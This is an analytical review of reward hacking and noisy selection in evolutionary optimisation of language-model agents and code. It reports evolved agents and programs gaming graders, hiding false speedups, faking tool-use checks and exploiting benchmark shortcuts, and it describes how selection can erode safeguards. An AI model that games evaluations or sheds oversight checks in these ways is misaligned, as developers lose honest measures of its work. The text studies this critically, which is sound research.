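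In the second, harder world, the agent is meant to water plants that dry out at random, but standing on one particular square makes every plant look watered. Every algorithm that used fitness found this square within its first 100 evaluations. When the archive methods sorted agents by how many plants they watered and how many squares they visited, some agents that actually watered plants survived. When novelty search with local competition instead compared agents by their sequences of moves, its entire final population tampered in all ten runs, because the agents had found many different routes to the same square.

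Diversity protected honest agents only if the designer's categories separated them from the tamperers. Counting watered plants comes close to measuring the intended aim directly, and Nilsen concedes that this choice may be unrealistically specific to the task. Even when the archive kept an honest agent, the tamperers had the highest fitness, so someone choosing by score would pick one of them.

Nilsen suggests that evolutionary algorithms are more likely to exploit a badly specified reward than reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reason given is that evolutionary algorithms try such varied solutions. The thesis did not train any agents by reinforcement learning or test evolution strategies. Later work on language models makes the opposite claim about evolution strategies.

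### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune language models with billions of weights. In each round, the strategy scores 30 randomly altered copies of the model, then moves the weights towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. The researchers compared this method with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely.

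Their evidence on reward hacking comes from training one model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give short answers. The reward was

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

For "Name one primary color", the shortest correct answer might be "Red". Any other three characters earn the same reward, so the measure is easy to exploit.

GRPO sometimes found it and produced short strings of meaningless symbols when there was no penalty, or only a small one, for moving away from the original model's behaviour. The evolution strategy did not hack, even though it had no such penalty. The table shows the main comparison, with four runs per setting. Divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities moved from the original. The averages leave out models that hacked.

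| Method | Penalty | Hacking seen | Mean reward | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | Yes | 0.867 | 0.86 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | Yes | 0.871 | 1.35 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | No | 0.911 | 1.59 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | No | 0.881 | 1.38 |
| Evolution strategy, smaller steps | None | No | 0.889 | 0.27 |
| Evolution strategy, larger steps | None | No | 0.919 | 0.81 |

This is a real difference at similar levels of reward, but the evidence is limited. It covers one model, one task and one flaw in the reward, and a moderate penalty stopped GRPO from hacking. The evolution strategy had only eight runs in this comparison. Even if it hacked in 31% of runs on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no hacking in eight runs.

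Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons why the evolution strategy hacks the reward less than GRPO. First, GRPO makes a random choice at every word or symbol, which gives it many chances to find a hack, while the evolution strategy randomly varies only the weights. Second, the evolution strategy needs weights whose close variants also score well, and the researchers expect close variants of a hack to score poorly. They say their broader account of why the methods differ still needs direct evidence.

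The argument about neighbours seems right for exploits that need very exact weights, and it agrees with Harris's result on broad and narrow fitness peaks. But it doesn't rule out exploits that survive small changes to the weights. An evolution strategy also found the Q*bert bug, although it selected only the top 50 offspring, which may favour unreliable exploits more than counting every offspring would.

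The 2026 conference version of *Evolution Strategies at Scale* still lists being less susceptible to reward hacking as one of the method's advantages. Two other groups compared the same methods in 2026, but they measured accuracy and forgetting rather than hacking, so their results are indirect evidence about the claim.

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' implementation of the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% accuracy for the evolution strategy and at most 14.8% for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. With the same model, Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for the evolution strategy and 56.4% for GRPO. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the reversal.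 If so, these differences could presumably also affect how often GRPO hacks the reward.

Evolution strategies do not always stay close to the original model, so the small divergence in the table may not explain how they avoid hacks in general. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a four-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn. After the first task, the evolution strategy had changed the model's behaviour on that task less than GRPO had. But training on mathematics then shifted the answers of the model trained with the evolution strategy to chemistry questions by 0.62 units of divergence, compared with 0.01 for GRPO.

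Most of the change to the weights was random drift. In Hoy and colleagues' analysis, the squared distance the weights drift is α²dT/N, where α is the step size, d the number of weights, T the number of rounds and N the number of copies. With α = 0.00075, four billion weights, 100 rounds and 30 copies, the formula gives a distance of about 87, and they measured 87.28. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.00. Changes that barely affect the training score build up because selection does not remove them. Abdi and colleagues likewise found that a model's performance on an older task kept falling after it had stopped improving on the new one.

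*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares reinforcement learning with GEPA, an evolutionary method that rewrites a model's prompts without changing its weights. GEPA tended to score lower than reinforcement learning on rewards that a model could hack.

This fits the claim that evolution hacks less, but GEPA's lower reward may only mean that it is a weaker search method. GEPA also relies on a language model to propose new prompts, and the models the researchers tried seemed to avoid suggesting cheating. When the researchers explicitly asked for hacks, with or without examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning, GEPA's final reward rose significantly in at least one environment.

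## Repeated-run experiments on evolving language-model agents

Many of the comparisons above rest on a few runs of each method, often too few to tell whether one method is better or was just luckier. Zeng and colleagues carried out 1,030 runs of seven methods for evolving language-model agents, using six models, and scored each run's output up to 16 times. Their Resolution Hypothesis is that such methods do produce better candidates, but stall because the scores are too noisy to show which ones are better.

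The model's weights stay fixed in all seven methods. Four rewrite text that the agent reads: GEPA evolves prompts, SkillOpt-Lite and Trace2Skill evolve skills (written instructions for a kind of task), and ReasoningBank collects memories of earlier attempts. HarnessLens, Meta-Harness and AHE edit more of the harness, such as tool descriptions and code. On most of the benchmarks, Trace2Skill and ReasoningBank keep every proposal, so they produce variation without selection. The main benchmarks were household tasks (ALFWorld), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), questions about US Treasury bulletins (OfficeQA) and command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench).

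### Two sources of variance

Someone who runs a method once and scores the result once gets a number that chance has affected twice, first during the run and then during the evaluation. In symbols,

Var(Ŷ) = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is the evaluation noise, meaning the variance in one unchanged candidate's score between evaluations, and τ² is the run-to-run variance in the final candidate's true quality between independent runs of the same method. Zeng and colleagues estimated σ² from the spread of repeated scores for each final candidate. They estimated τ² by taking the variance of the candidates' mean scores and subtracting σ²/M, the noise left in each mean after averaging M evaluations.

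Either source of variation can be the larger one. When AHE evolved a harness for the small model GPT-5.4 nano on SpreadsheetBench, σ was 1.9 points and τ was 12.2, so repeating the whole run could change the score much more than scoring the same harness again. When Trace2Skill ran on Terminal-Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, σ was 4.1 and the estimate of τ was zero. Scores varied considerably across the eight runs, even though the skills they produced were indistinguishable in quality.

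Scoring an evolved agent and the agent it started from many times is enough to find out whether the evolved one is better. Comparing two methods also requires many runs, because re-evaluating the agents does not reduce τ.

Published comparisons rarely include repeated runs. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers and found that the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variance, and only six averaged more than one run. On Terminal-Bench, detecting a true lead of 3.4 points 80% of the time would take about 23 runs per method, or about three if the researchers scored each run's product many times. With one run per method and one score per run, the best of the four text-based methods came first only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

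### Could selection recognise the better candidate?

Selection can only work if some candidates are better than others, so Zeng and colleagues first checked whether they were. A language model wrote 100 skills after studying attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks, and an agent tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. Picking the best of the 100 skills for each task gave an estimated success rate of 61.8%, compared with 49.2% for a skill drawn at random. Most of that difference is luck, because the same procedure gave 58.4% for 100 simulated skills of equal quality. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that the skills really differ, but this excess ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points under other settings of the statistical model, and at the lowest value it was too small to rule out luck.

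They also mention that the best single skill averaged 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the pool's mean. This lead would be unconvincing evidence by itself, because each average covers only 160 attempts. Noise alone could give each average a standard deviation of up to 4 points, and the luckiest of 100 equally good skills would then beat the mean by about 10 points. The noise is somewhat smaller if the tasks differ in difficulty, but probably not by enough to rule out luck.

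The researchers tested selection itself with a second pool of 100 skills on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Each selector used one attempt per skill on each task, except the rules built into SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, which used two. The researchers used the remaining attempts to estimate which skills were really better.

| Selector | How often it picked the better of two skills |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% |
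| Score from one attempt | 49.7% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's own rule | 48.6% |
| GEPA's own rule | 48.6% |
| Language-model judges reading the full attempt | 45.4% to 49.0% |

Selection by score also accepted many skills that were worse than no skill. These made up 30.5% of the pool and 62.1% of the accepted skills. The second figure is uncertain by more than 40 percentage points either way, so selection may have done no worse than chance.

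This test is harsher than a real run because it compares skills one task at a time. Each attempt either passes or fails, so many pairs tie, and breaking ties at random pulls the result towards 50%. In an actual run on Terminal-Bench, SkillOpt-Lite adds up the results of 18 validation tasks, but the total is still noisy. Noise of 4 points over the benchmark's 53 test tasks implies about 7 points over 18 tasks. By the earlier formula for two siblings, a skill that is really three points better would outscore its rival only 62% of the time.

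### Gains that disappeared on re-evaluation

Weak selection should produce runs in which recorded scores rise but the agents do not improve. Zeng and colleagues checked this by recovering all 119 versions that SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA had produced on Terminal-Bench, in eight runs for each method with each of two models. They rescored every version on the same 18 validation tasks, aiming for eight attempts per task instead of the original one. The scores recorded during evolution had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model, but on re-evaluation the change ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

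Re-evaluation on the same tasks removes only the effect of luck, and luck alone could produce a rise of about this size. If a run scores its starting skill and three edits once each, and all four are equally good, the highest score will be on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, assuming normally distributed noise. With a standard deviation of 7 points, the recorded gain would average about 7 points. One task is worth 5.6 points on this set, so the whole recorded gain came to between one and two tasks.

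Noisy selection also makes runs diverge. All the runs started from the same agent, but by the final round the standard deviation of their true quality was roughly 2 to 5 points. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in agents that learn by storing memories of earlier tasks. Adding memory raised the variance between runs in 17 of 24 cases, because early accidents affect what the agent stores and therefore what it does later. Three runs per case is very few for estimating a variance, but if memory made no difference and the cases were independent, 17 or more increases would occur only about 3% of the time.

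More evaluations per candidate did help. In another experiment with 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 validation attempts per task instead of using one. The mean test score of the final agents rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary candidate would sometimes score as high as 80% by luck and become the parent. No later candidate could then beat that score, and the run stalled within four rounds. This is the problem of the lucky stored score described in the section on inheritance, and here it seems to have prevented several points of real improvement.

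Recorded gains can be real when the evaluation is precise enough. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) describes a customer-service agent whose developers used extra trials to reduce noise. The eight updates they accepted raised scores on the official benchmark tasks by almost as much as on the validation tasks. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.89 without the largest, and differed by at most 2.1 points.

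The same developers measured how misleading it would have been to compare new attempts with old results instead of rerunning both versions of the agent. When the unchanged agent tried again, its success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% on tasks they had picked because it failed them, and fell from 100% to 92.9% on tasks it had always solved. Comparing against the old results would have reversed 22 of 60 decisions about whether to keep a change.

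### Exploits large enough to stand out

Some published gains are 10 to 40 points, far too large for noise to explain. Because noisy selection favours large exploits, Zeng and colleagues audited the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks with three models.

The researchers first looked for a single instruction that could account for each gain. A language model flagged suspicious instructions in the evolved text, and the researchers checked these by hand. They then wrote the most likely one as a single rule, added it to the unevolved agent and did not revise it after seeing the result. Across 27 combinations of benchmark and model with gains above 3 points, adding one sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

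They then repaired the evaluations that had a shortcut and scored the same evolved agents again. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

The table gives three of the cases, all with the model GPT-5.6 Luna. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original evaluation: unevolved | With one added rule | Evolved | Repaired evaluation: unevolved | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3 | 75.2 | 73.7 | 69.4 | 75.3 |
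| AIME 2025 | 11.5 | 69.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 | 82.8 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0 | 46.7 | 73.8 | 60.8 | 59.6 |

On SpreadsheetBench, the grading program read the cells of a workbook without recalculating it, so it treated every formula as an empty cell. The rule required the agent to compute each result in Python and write the number into the cell, never a formula. This doubled Luna's score without improving its ability to work with spreadsheets.

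AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition problems in mathematics. The grading program accepted only a bare integer, so it marked Luna wrong on most of the problems it had solved. It is debatable whether learning the right format is an exploit. It is useful to a designer who needs machine-readable answers, but a designer who wanted a model that was better at mathematics gained almost nothing.

In LiveMathematicianBench, an agent must pick the strongest provable statement out of five. In 85 of the benchmark's 177 questions, one option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proven, and this option is the right answer in all 85. An agent can answer those questions correctly without doing any mathematics by always picking it. The evolved skill did not help on the 60 test questions without this option.

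The single rule recovered little of this last gain because the models often did not follow it. Luna chose the option on 27% of the questions where it was correct when given the rule, and on 92% when given the evolved skill. The skill included a reason (the concrete options are "almost always deliberately understated"), made the option the default and repeated the advice just before the final answer. Evolution had therefore both found the exploit and improved its wording.

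SpreadsheetBench also provides a nearly direct test of whether noise favours large exploits. Under the original grader, writing values instead of formulas added about 30 points to the score, and this habit emerged in all eight SkillOpt-Lite runs with GPT-5.4 nano. Under the repaired grader, it still added about 6 points, equivalent to only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, because the recalculation software could not handle some formulas. When the researchers evolved agents again under the repaired grader, only 2 of the 12 results kept the habit.

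Large improvements that don't rely on exploits are just as easy to notice. On ALFWorld, where the audit found no shortcut, Meta-Harness and AHE raised the scores of two models by 16 to 32 points. The starting agent could see only the last two steps of its history, and a run that changed only this setting gained 29 points. On HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, GEPA kept gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points after the repair because its agents had become better at finding the relevant articles.

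The audit looked at the largest gains, so its medians probably overstate the share of exploits in typical gains. The researchers wrote each rule after reading the evolved text, so the results show that one sentence is often enough, but the rest of the text may still be useful. Repairs can also miss exploits. With two of the models, AHE gained 11 to 13 points on the spreadsheet tasks that asked for a formula but only 3 to 4 on the others, because the repaired grader still compared values and accepted a plain number in place of a formula.

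### How far chance alone carries a lineage

An exploit or a lucky score does more damage if the agent that has it becomes the ancestor of most of the population. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tracked descent in populations of 20 agents. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task.

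In each of 25 rounds, all the agents answered the same arithmetic question, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one of two markets, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, accuracy didn't affect earnings, but the agent paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) that it wrote. Bankrupt agents left the population. To replace each one, a language model rewrote the prompt of an agent drawn from the five most profitable. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was given the market's payment rules.

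A third, neutral condition had no money. In each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two agents, also chosen at random. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens, first to last round | Founding lineages left at the end | Leading lineage's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |
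| Selected for accuracy | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Selected for low token use | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |

Each of the 20 founders started with 5% of the population. In the neutral condition, where no prompt had an advantage in reproduction, the leading lineage still reached 32% on average. Random removals wiped out some lineages permanently and others took their places, a process biologists call genetic drift. In a population this small, a lineage can hold a third of the agents after 25 rounds without merit, an exploit or even a lucky score. Only a share well above 32% needs another explanation.

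The baseline is a fair comparison for the token market, which replaced 1.99 agents per round, almost the same as the neutral condition. It is too high for the accuracy market, which replaced only 0.74. If replacement were random, two agents from the final population would share a founder about 22% of the time at the neutral rate and about 9% at the accuracy market's rate. Chance would therefore have produced less dominance in the accuracy market, so the 47% is stronger evidence against chance than the baseline suggests.

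The gap between 47% and 93% reflects how often agents were replaced in each market as well as how strong selection was. By the last round, the average agent in the accuracy market was making a profit of about 70 units per round, so few agents were still going bankrupt. The average agent in the token market was still losing about 60 units per round, so replacements continued and gave the leading lineage more chances to spread.

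Prompts in the token market came to include instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". Such a prompt is an exploit if the buyer wants correct answers. Pilgrim and colleagues are reluctant to call it reward hacking because they never specified a reward function, but the payment rule acted as one. The rule may also have overcome an opposite tendency, since prompts in the neutral condition seemed to drift towards longer and more accurate working, although ten runs were too few to confirm this. The experiment used one model and one kind of task, so the exact shares are unlikely to carry over to other systems.

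### Parents' scores and their descendants

Selection by score works only if parents with higher scores tend to have better descendants. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports data on this from a system that evolves learning algorithms. The system started from GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that Qiu and colleagues compared with evolution strategies. A language model proposed changes to the algorithm, and the system trained a small model with each new version and scored that model on six sets of mathematics problems. Of the 64 algorithms evaluated, the best scored 52.5, compared with 47.8 for GRPO.

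The system kept three parents in each round, and Xia and colleagues compared each parent's score with that of its best descendant. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent had the higher-scoring best descendant, so parents' scores predicted which would have the better descendant about as well as chance. In one round the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest-scoring parent became an ancestor of the algorithm that reached 52.5, while the highest-scoring one never had a descendant above 48.4.

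The result is slightly better when counted by round. The top-scoring parent had the best descendant in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with about 7 expected from picking one of the three parents at random.

Xia and colleagues describe this evidence as retrospective, not causal, and there are several reasons to be careful with it:

- The system also chose parents for their diversity and predicted potential. A parent with a low score needed some other advantage to be kept, which weakens the link between score and success among the parents that remain.
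- A lineage with more descendants has more chances to produce one with a high score, whether by merit or luck.
- The scores depend on small tests. The best algorithm solved five more AIME 2025 problems than GRPO, out of 30, and that accounts for most of its lead.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, removed some of these problems by giving every parent the same number of offspring. They first ran four methods (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA) with the model GPT-5.4 on two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and a set of banking customer-service tasks. Each method started from two different harnesses, which gave 16 evolved agents in four pools of four. They then used one fixed procedure to make three offspring from each agent. They scored parents and offspring eight times on held-out tasks and subtracted each parent's score from its offspring's average. In all four pools,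 the highest-scoring parent was not the one whose offspring improved on it the most on average.

The top scorer was not the best improver in any of the four pools, but this is weak evidence against selecting by score. It would happen 32% of the time if score and improvement were unrelated. The comparison is also biased against high scorers, because improvement is measured from the parent's own noisy score. A parent that got lucky looks both better than it is and harder to improve. Judging by how much the agents' scores varied between passes, the noise in a parent's score was probably about 2 points or more.

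Improvement over the parent is also an imperfect measure of a parent's value for breeding. A parent scoring 70% whose offspring average 71% is more useful than one scoring 60% whose offspring average 65%, although the second shows more improvement. In one pool, every parent's offspring averaged at least 2 points below the parent, so even the "largest improvement" was a decline.

The existing selection rules from HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA picked the best improver with an average probability of 56% to 60% on Terminal-Bench but only 9% to 18% on the banking tasks, where a random pick would have been right 25% of the time. Each benchmark had only two pools, so the difference between benchmarks could easily be due to chance.

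A stricter rule for keeping candidates rejected the best one more often. Wang and colleagues replayed admission decisions on 16 pools of four candidates. The methods' original rules, most of which admit any candidate that completes its evaluation, kept the best candidate in 15 pools. A rule that demanded a higher score and limited losses on individual tasks kept it in only six. The stricter rule was based on two attempts per task, and with so little evidence, such a rule will reject good candidates along with lucky ones.

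### Gains on held-out tasks

Evolved agents do sometimes improve, despite the null results on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues compared their 16 evolved agents with the agents they had started from, on tasks not used in the search, and ten had a higher average success rate.

The conflict with Zeng and colleagues' findings is weaker than it appears. If evolution had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 23% chance that ten or more of the 16 agents improved. Each of the 16 lineages comes from a single run, so the result includes all the run-to-run variation that Zeng and colleagues measured. On the held-out Terminal-Bench tasks alone, GEPA's agent gained about 6 points with one harness and lost about 7 with the other.

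AHE has the strongest evidence of a real effect, improving on the held-out tasks in all four settings by roughly 3 to 8 points. Its selection rule takes the newest eligible version as the next parent, whatever its score, so most of its progress must have come from good proposals rather than selection between candidates. That fits the Resolution Hypothesis fairly well. But AHE is the most successful of four methods, which makes luck more likely, and its results were less consistent in the repeated runs by Zeng and colleagues. They tested it on Terminal-Bench with three other models and found average changes of −4.1, −0.8 and +4.8 points. They ran it for five rounds, compared with 20 generations for Wang and colleagues, which may explain part of the difference.

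All 16 evolved agents solved some tasks that the starting agent had failed in all eight attempts, and failed others that the starting agent had solved at least once. Wang and colleagues interpret this as evolution gaining some abilities and losing others. That surely explains some of the changes, but two evaluations of the same unchanged agent would also differ. An agent that solves a task 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, so about half the time it would solve the task in one evaluation and fail it in the other.

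### Where the results may not apply

Zeng and colleagues studied only agents with frozen weights, and noise may matter more or less when the weights are trained. They tested individual candidates only on Terminal-Bench, using one model for the two pools of skills and two models for the re-evaluated runs. Terminal-Bench was the noisiest of their four main benchmarks, so selection could work better on the others.

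There was little sign that stronger models were more consistent on Terminal-Bench, where the median noise was between 3.5 and 4.0 points for all three models. Lower noise would make improvements easier to detect, but noise shrank mainly on benchmarks that a model had almost mastered, where there was little left to improve.

Zeng and colleagues leave open whether these results hold for program evolution, where each candidate is a program that directly solves the task, such as a faster routine for a graphics processor. If the scoring is deterministic, the same program gets the same score every time and σ is zero, which rules out lucky scores but not exploits. Small improvements can then accumulate, and Zeng and colleagues point to steady gains reported in several areas.

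## Cheating in systems that evolve code, and whether descendants inherit it

Programs can exploit a scoring method even when it is deterministic, and people have found exploits in several systems that evolve code. In some of these systems, the evolving program is an agent that writes code, so an exploit could affect how its descendants work as well as their scores.

### Reports from use

One of the 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The evolving programs could not edit the evaluation function, so they could exploit it only through what they returned. Specialists at Google DeepMind had already seen programs score well by returning an unexpected type of data, and the program that redefined the length of a list seems to have done the same.

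Bäuerle and colleagues don't say how the user noticed the redefined list. Users seldom read the evolved programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. Instead, they looked at the chart of best scores and at pictures of the mathematical objects the programs built, and often ran a short exploratory experiment before restarting a modified version. The study counted experiments but not hacks, so its description of hacking as frequent rests on interviews and messages.

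The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used it to try to fix a fault in which a language model writes as if it had run a tool when it had not. Their software added special markers to the log whenever a tool ran, and a checking function treated any such markers in the model's own text as signs of imitation. One variant scored highly on this test without solving the problem, which someone must have discovered by examining its behavior, since the score did not reveal it. Another variant made some progress without gaming the test. Gaming was more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions while modifying itself.

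The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors (GPUs). The Tokyo company Sakana AI announced it in February 2025 and reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on common machine-learning operations. Outside readers tested the published code and found that some of the speedups were not real. Sakana then added a correction to its announcement, explaining that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the check for correct results. The company credited the readers and said it had closed many such loopholes.

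These reports show that evolved code can exploit its evaluator, including in ways its developers miss. They don't trace an exploit from parent to offspring.

### Does a cheat pass to every descendant?

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, argue that descendants inherit a cheat when it is part of an agent's design. If an ordinary agent games its reward, the damage ends when that agent is retired. In a system that evolves agent designs, selection can make the exploit part of the design, and every later agent built from that design starts with it. The variants that best exploit the flaw in the reward leave the most offspring, so over many generations the population converges on exploiting it almost perfectly.

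They add that selection also works against safeguards. A permission check makes an agent slower and blocks some actions that would have earned points, so a variant without the check has an advantage. Each generation might weaken a safeguard too slightly for anyone to notice, and after ten generations nothing recognisable of it might be left.

This part of the survey is reasoning supported by citations to other people's work, and the survey's own experiment measured something narrower. Lin and colleagues planted 40 pieces of harmful content in two open-source AI assistants that can learn from their interactions. Hermes can save new skills automatically, and all 40 persisted that way. OpenClaw held each one for a person's approval, so none persisted. The experiment shows that planted content can outlast the session in which it arrived, but it did not include a population competing on a score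 or exploits that arose by themselves, and it did not count descendants.

The argument is sound within its limits, but "every descendant" is too strong. Offspring can lose a cheat when a rewrite removes it, and in the earlier takeover calculation an exploit died out once mutation destroyed it in at least half the offspring. A designer can also notice the cheat and change the measure. Most importantly, the argument assumes that cheating raises the score used for selection. Selection would not favor a habit of gaming some other score and might well work against it.

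### A lineage selected on private grades

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, provides a partial test. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent repeatedly edits a program to raise a score it can see. When it has used up a fixed budget, it submits one solution. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness, while the models stay fixed.

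Selection does not use the visible scores. Each task has a second score, calculated on data that the research agent never sees, and an agent's grade is

g(a) = (1/T) × the sum of the private scores of its submitted solutions over T tasks

The tasks covered machine learning, optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and the engineering of agent harnesses. A rewritten agent replaced the current best only if its private grade was higher, so an agent would get no credit for raising its visible score by memorising the visible data. The private grades were hidden from the inner agent, but the outer-loop agent read those of all earlier candidates, so the lineage could still have overfitted to them.

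The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. The loop accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best on the visible scores, so selecting on those scores would have favored them.

Seven acceptances alone are not strong evidence of progress, because the run would still have accepted about four rewrites on average if all 100 agents had been equally good and only noise separated their grades. Two further runs accepted two and four. Benchmarks that were not used for selection give better evidence. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems, the final agent averaged 1,790 and the starting agent 1,536, with standard errors of 9 and 33.

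Srikanth and colleagues then measured cheating on a kind of task not in the selection set. They asked agents along the lineage to speed up GPU kernels, small routines that do the heavy arithmetic in machine learning. Each agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then put the kernel into a real model's training program and measured how much of the speedup survived. They counted a kernel as a reward hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation and then either lost more than half of its speedup in training or crashed.

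They tested 38 pairs, each consisting of a kernel and a training program. The counts and ranges in this table are calculated from the published percentages, treating the 38 pairs as independent.

| Agent | Reward hacks | Rate | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the lineage | 21 of 38 | 55% | 40% to 70% |
| Accepted at step 47 | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26% to 55% |
| Accepted at step 85 | 12 of 38 | 32% | 19% to 47% |
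| Built by engineers | 15 of 38 | 39% | 26% to 55% |

The fall from first to last is 24 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 2 to 45. The rate probably fell, but these data are too imprecise to tell whether it fell a little or by most of its original value. The final agent's lead over the engineers' agent amounts to three pairs, which could easily be due to chance.

Since each agent faced the same 38 pairs, a paired comparison could be more precise, but its result depends on how many pairs changed in each direction. If nine pairs stopped counting as hacks and none started, a change at least that lopsided would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. If 14 stopped and five started, it would occur about 6% of the time. The published totals fit either case. Some kernels may also appear in more than one pair, which would make the effective sample smaller than 38.

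All of this concerns one lineage. Zeng and colleagues found that independent runs of the same method can produce very different results. Measuring how much the cheating rate varies from run to run would require the same kernel test on several lineages, rather than more kernels on this one.

It is also unclear how well the rate measures willingness to cheat. A kernel that crashes during training can count as a hack whether the agent exploited the speed test or made an honest mistake, so a more careful agent would have a lower rate even if it was just as ready to cheat. An agent could also have a lower rate because it failed to speed kernels up, since a kernel must be faster in isolation to count as a hack.

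Srikanth and colleagues say they can't identify which rewrites caused the fall, but they describe some candidates in the final agent. One is a fixed line in every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that a private test will decide its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. Another asks the model to try again if its code is nearly empty. A third was meant to avoid choosing solutions with one lucky high score, but it never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it over the held-out runs. The reminder seems the most likely of these to matter for kernels, though nobody has tested the agent without it.

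These additions go against the prediction that selection strips out safeguards. In this lineage, selection kept instructions that discourage overfitting, presumably because the private grade rewarded solutions that generalised, or at least did not penalise the extra instructions. One lineage can't refute a general tendency, but it shows that whether selection keeps or removes safeguards depends on the fitness measure.

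The final agent also contained a patch that fixed a fault in one task's private scoring script, which crashed on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it might have exploited it. That is fair, but the repair presumably also raised the agent's grade without improving its solutions. And if an evolved agent's code can repair the calculation of a private score, other code could presumably corrupt that calculation.

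AIDE² is an incomplete test of the inheritance argument because the researchers did not evolve a second lineage on the visible scores for comparison. Their result shows that an ancestor's tendency to cheat can weaken in its descendants when selection doesn't reward it, though about a third of the pairs still counted as hacks at the end. Lin and colleagues worry about what happens when the measure does reward cheating, a situation AIDE² was designed to avoid.

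### Selecting on visible tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), an earlier benchmark from the same company, shows what can happen when the search uses visible scores. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests that checked features one at a time. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query.

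The measure of cheating is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

The agents worked inside search procedures that treated each version of the program as a node in a tree and produced new versions by editing old ones. One procedure, AIDE, usually expanded the version with the highest visible score. Another kept a single line of edits and stored the best version so far. A third continued from the latest version. The first two closely resemble the evolutionary loop, with the visible pass rate as the fitness measure.

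Nearly all the agents had nearly perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two grew with the size of the task. For the worst tenth of runs, it increased by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

More iteration did not close the gap. Among the middle half of runs, the average gap for the agents Codex and Claude Code started fairly small and rose in later steps. The worst cases persisted throughout and often got worse. No search procedure was consistently better. The procedure that remembers the best version so far gave the largest gap with Codex, but AIDE gave the largest with another agent, OpenCode.

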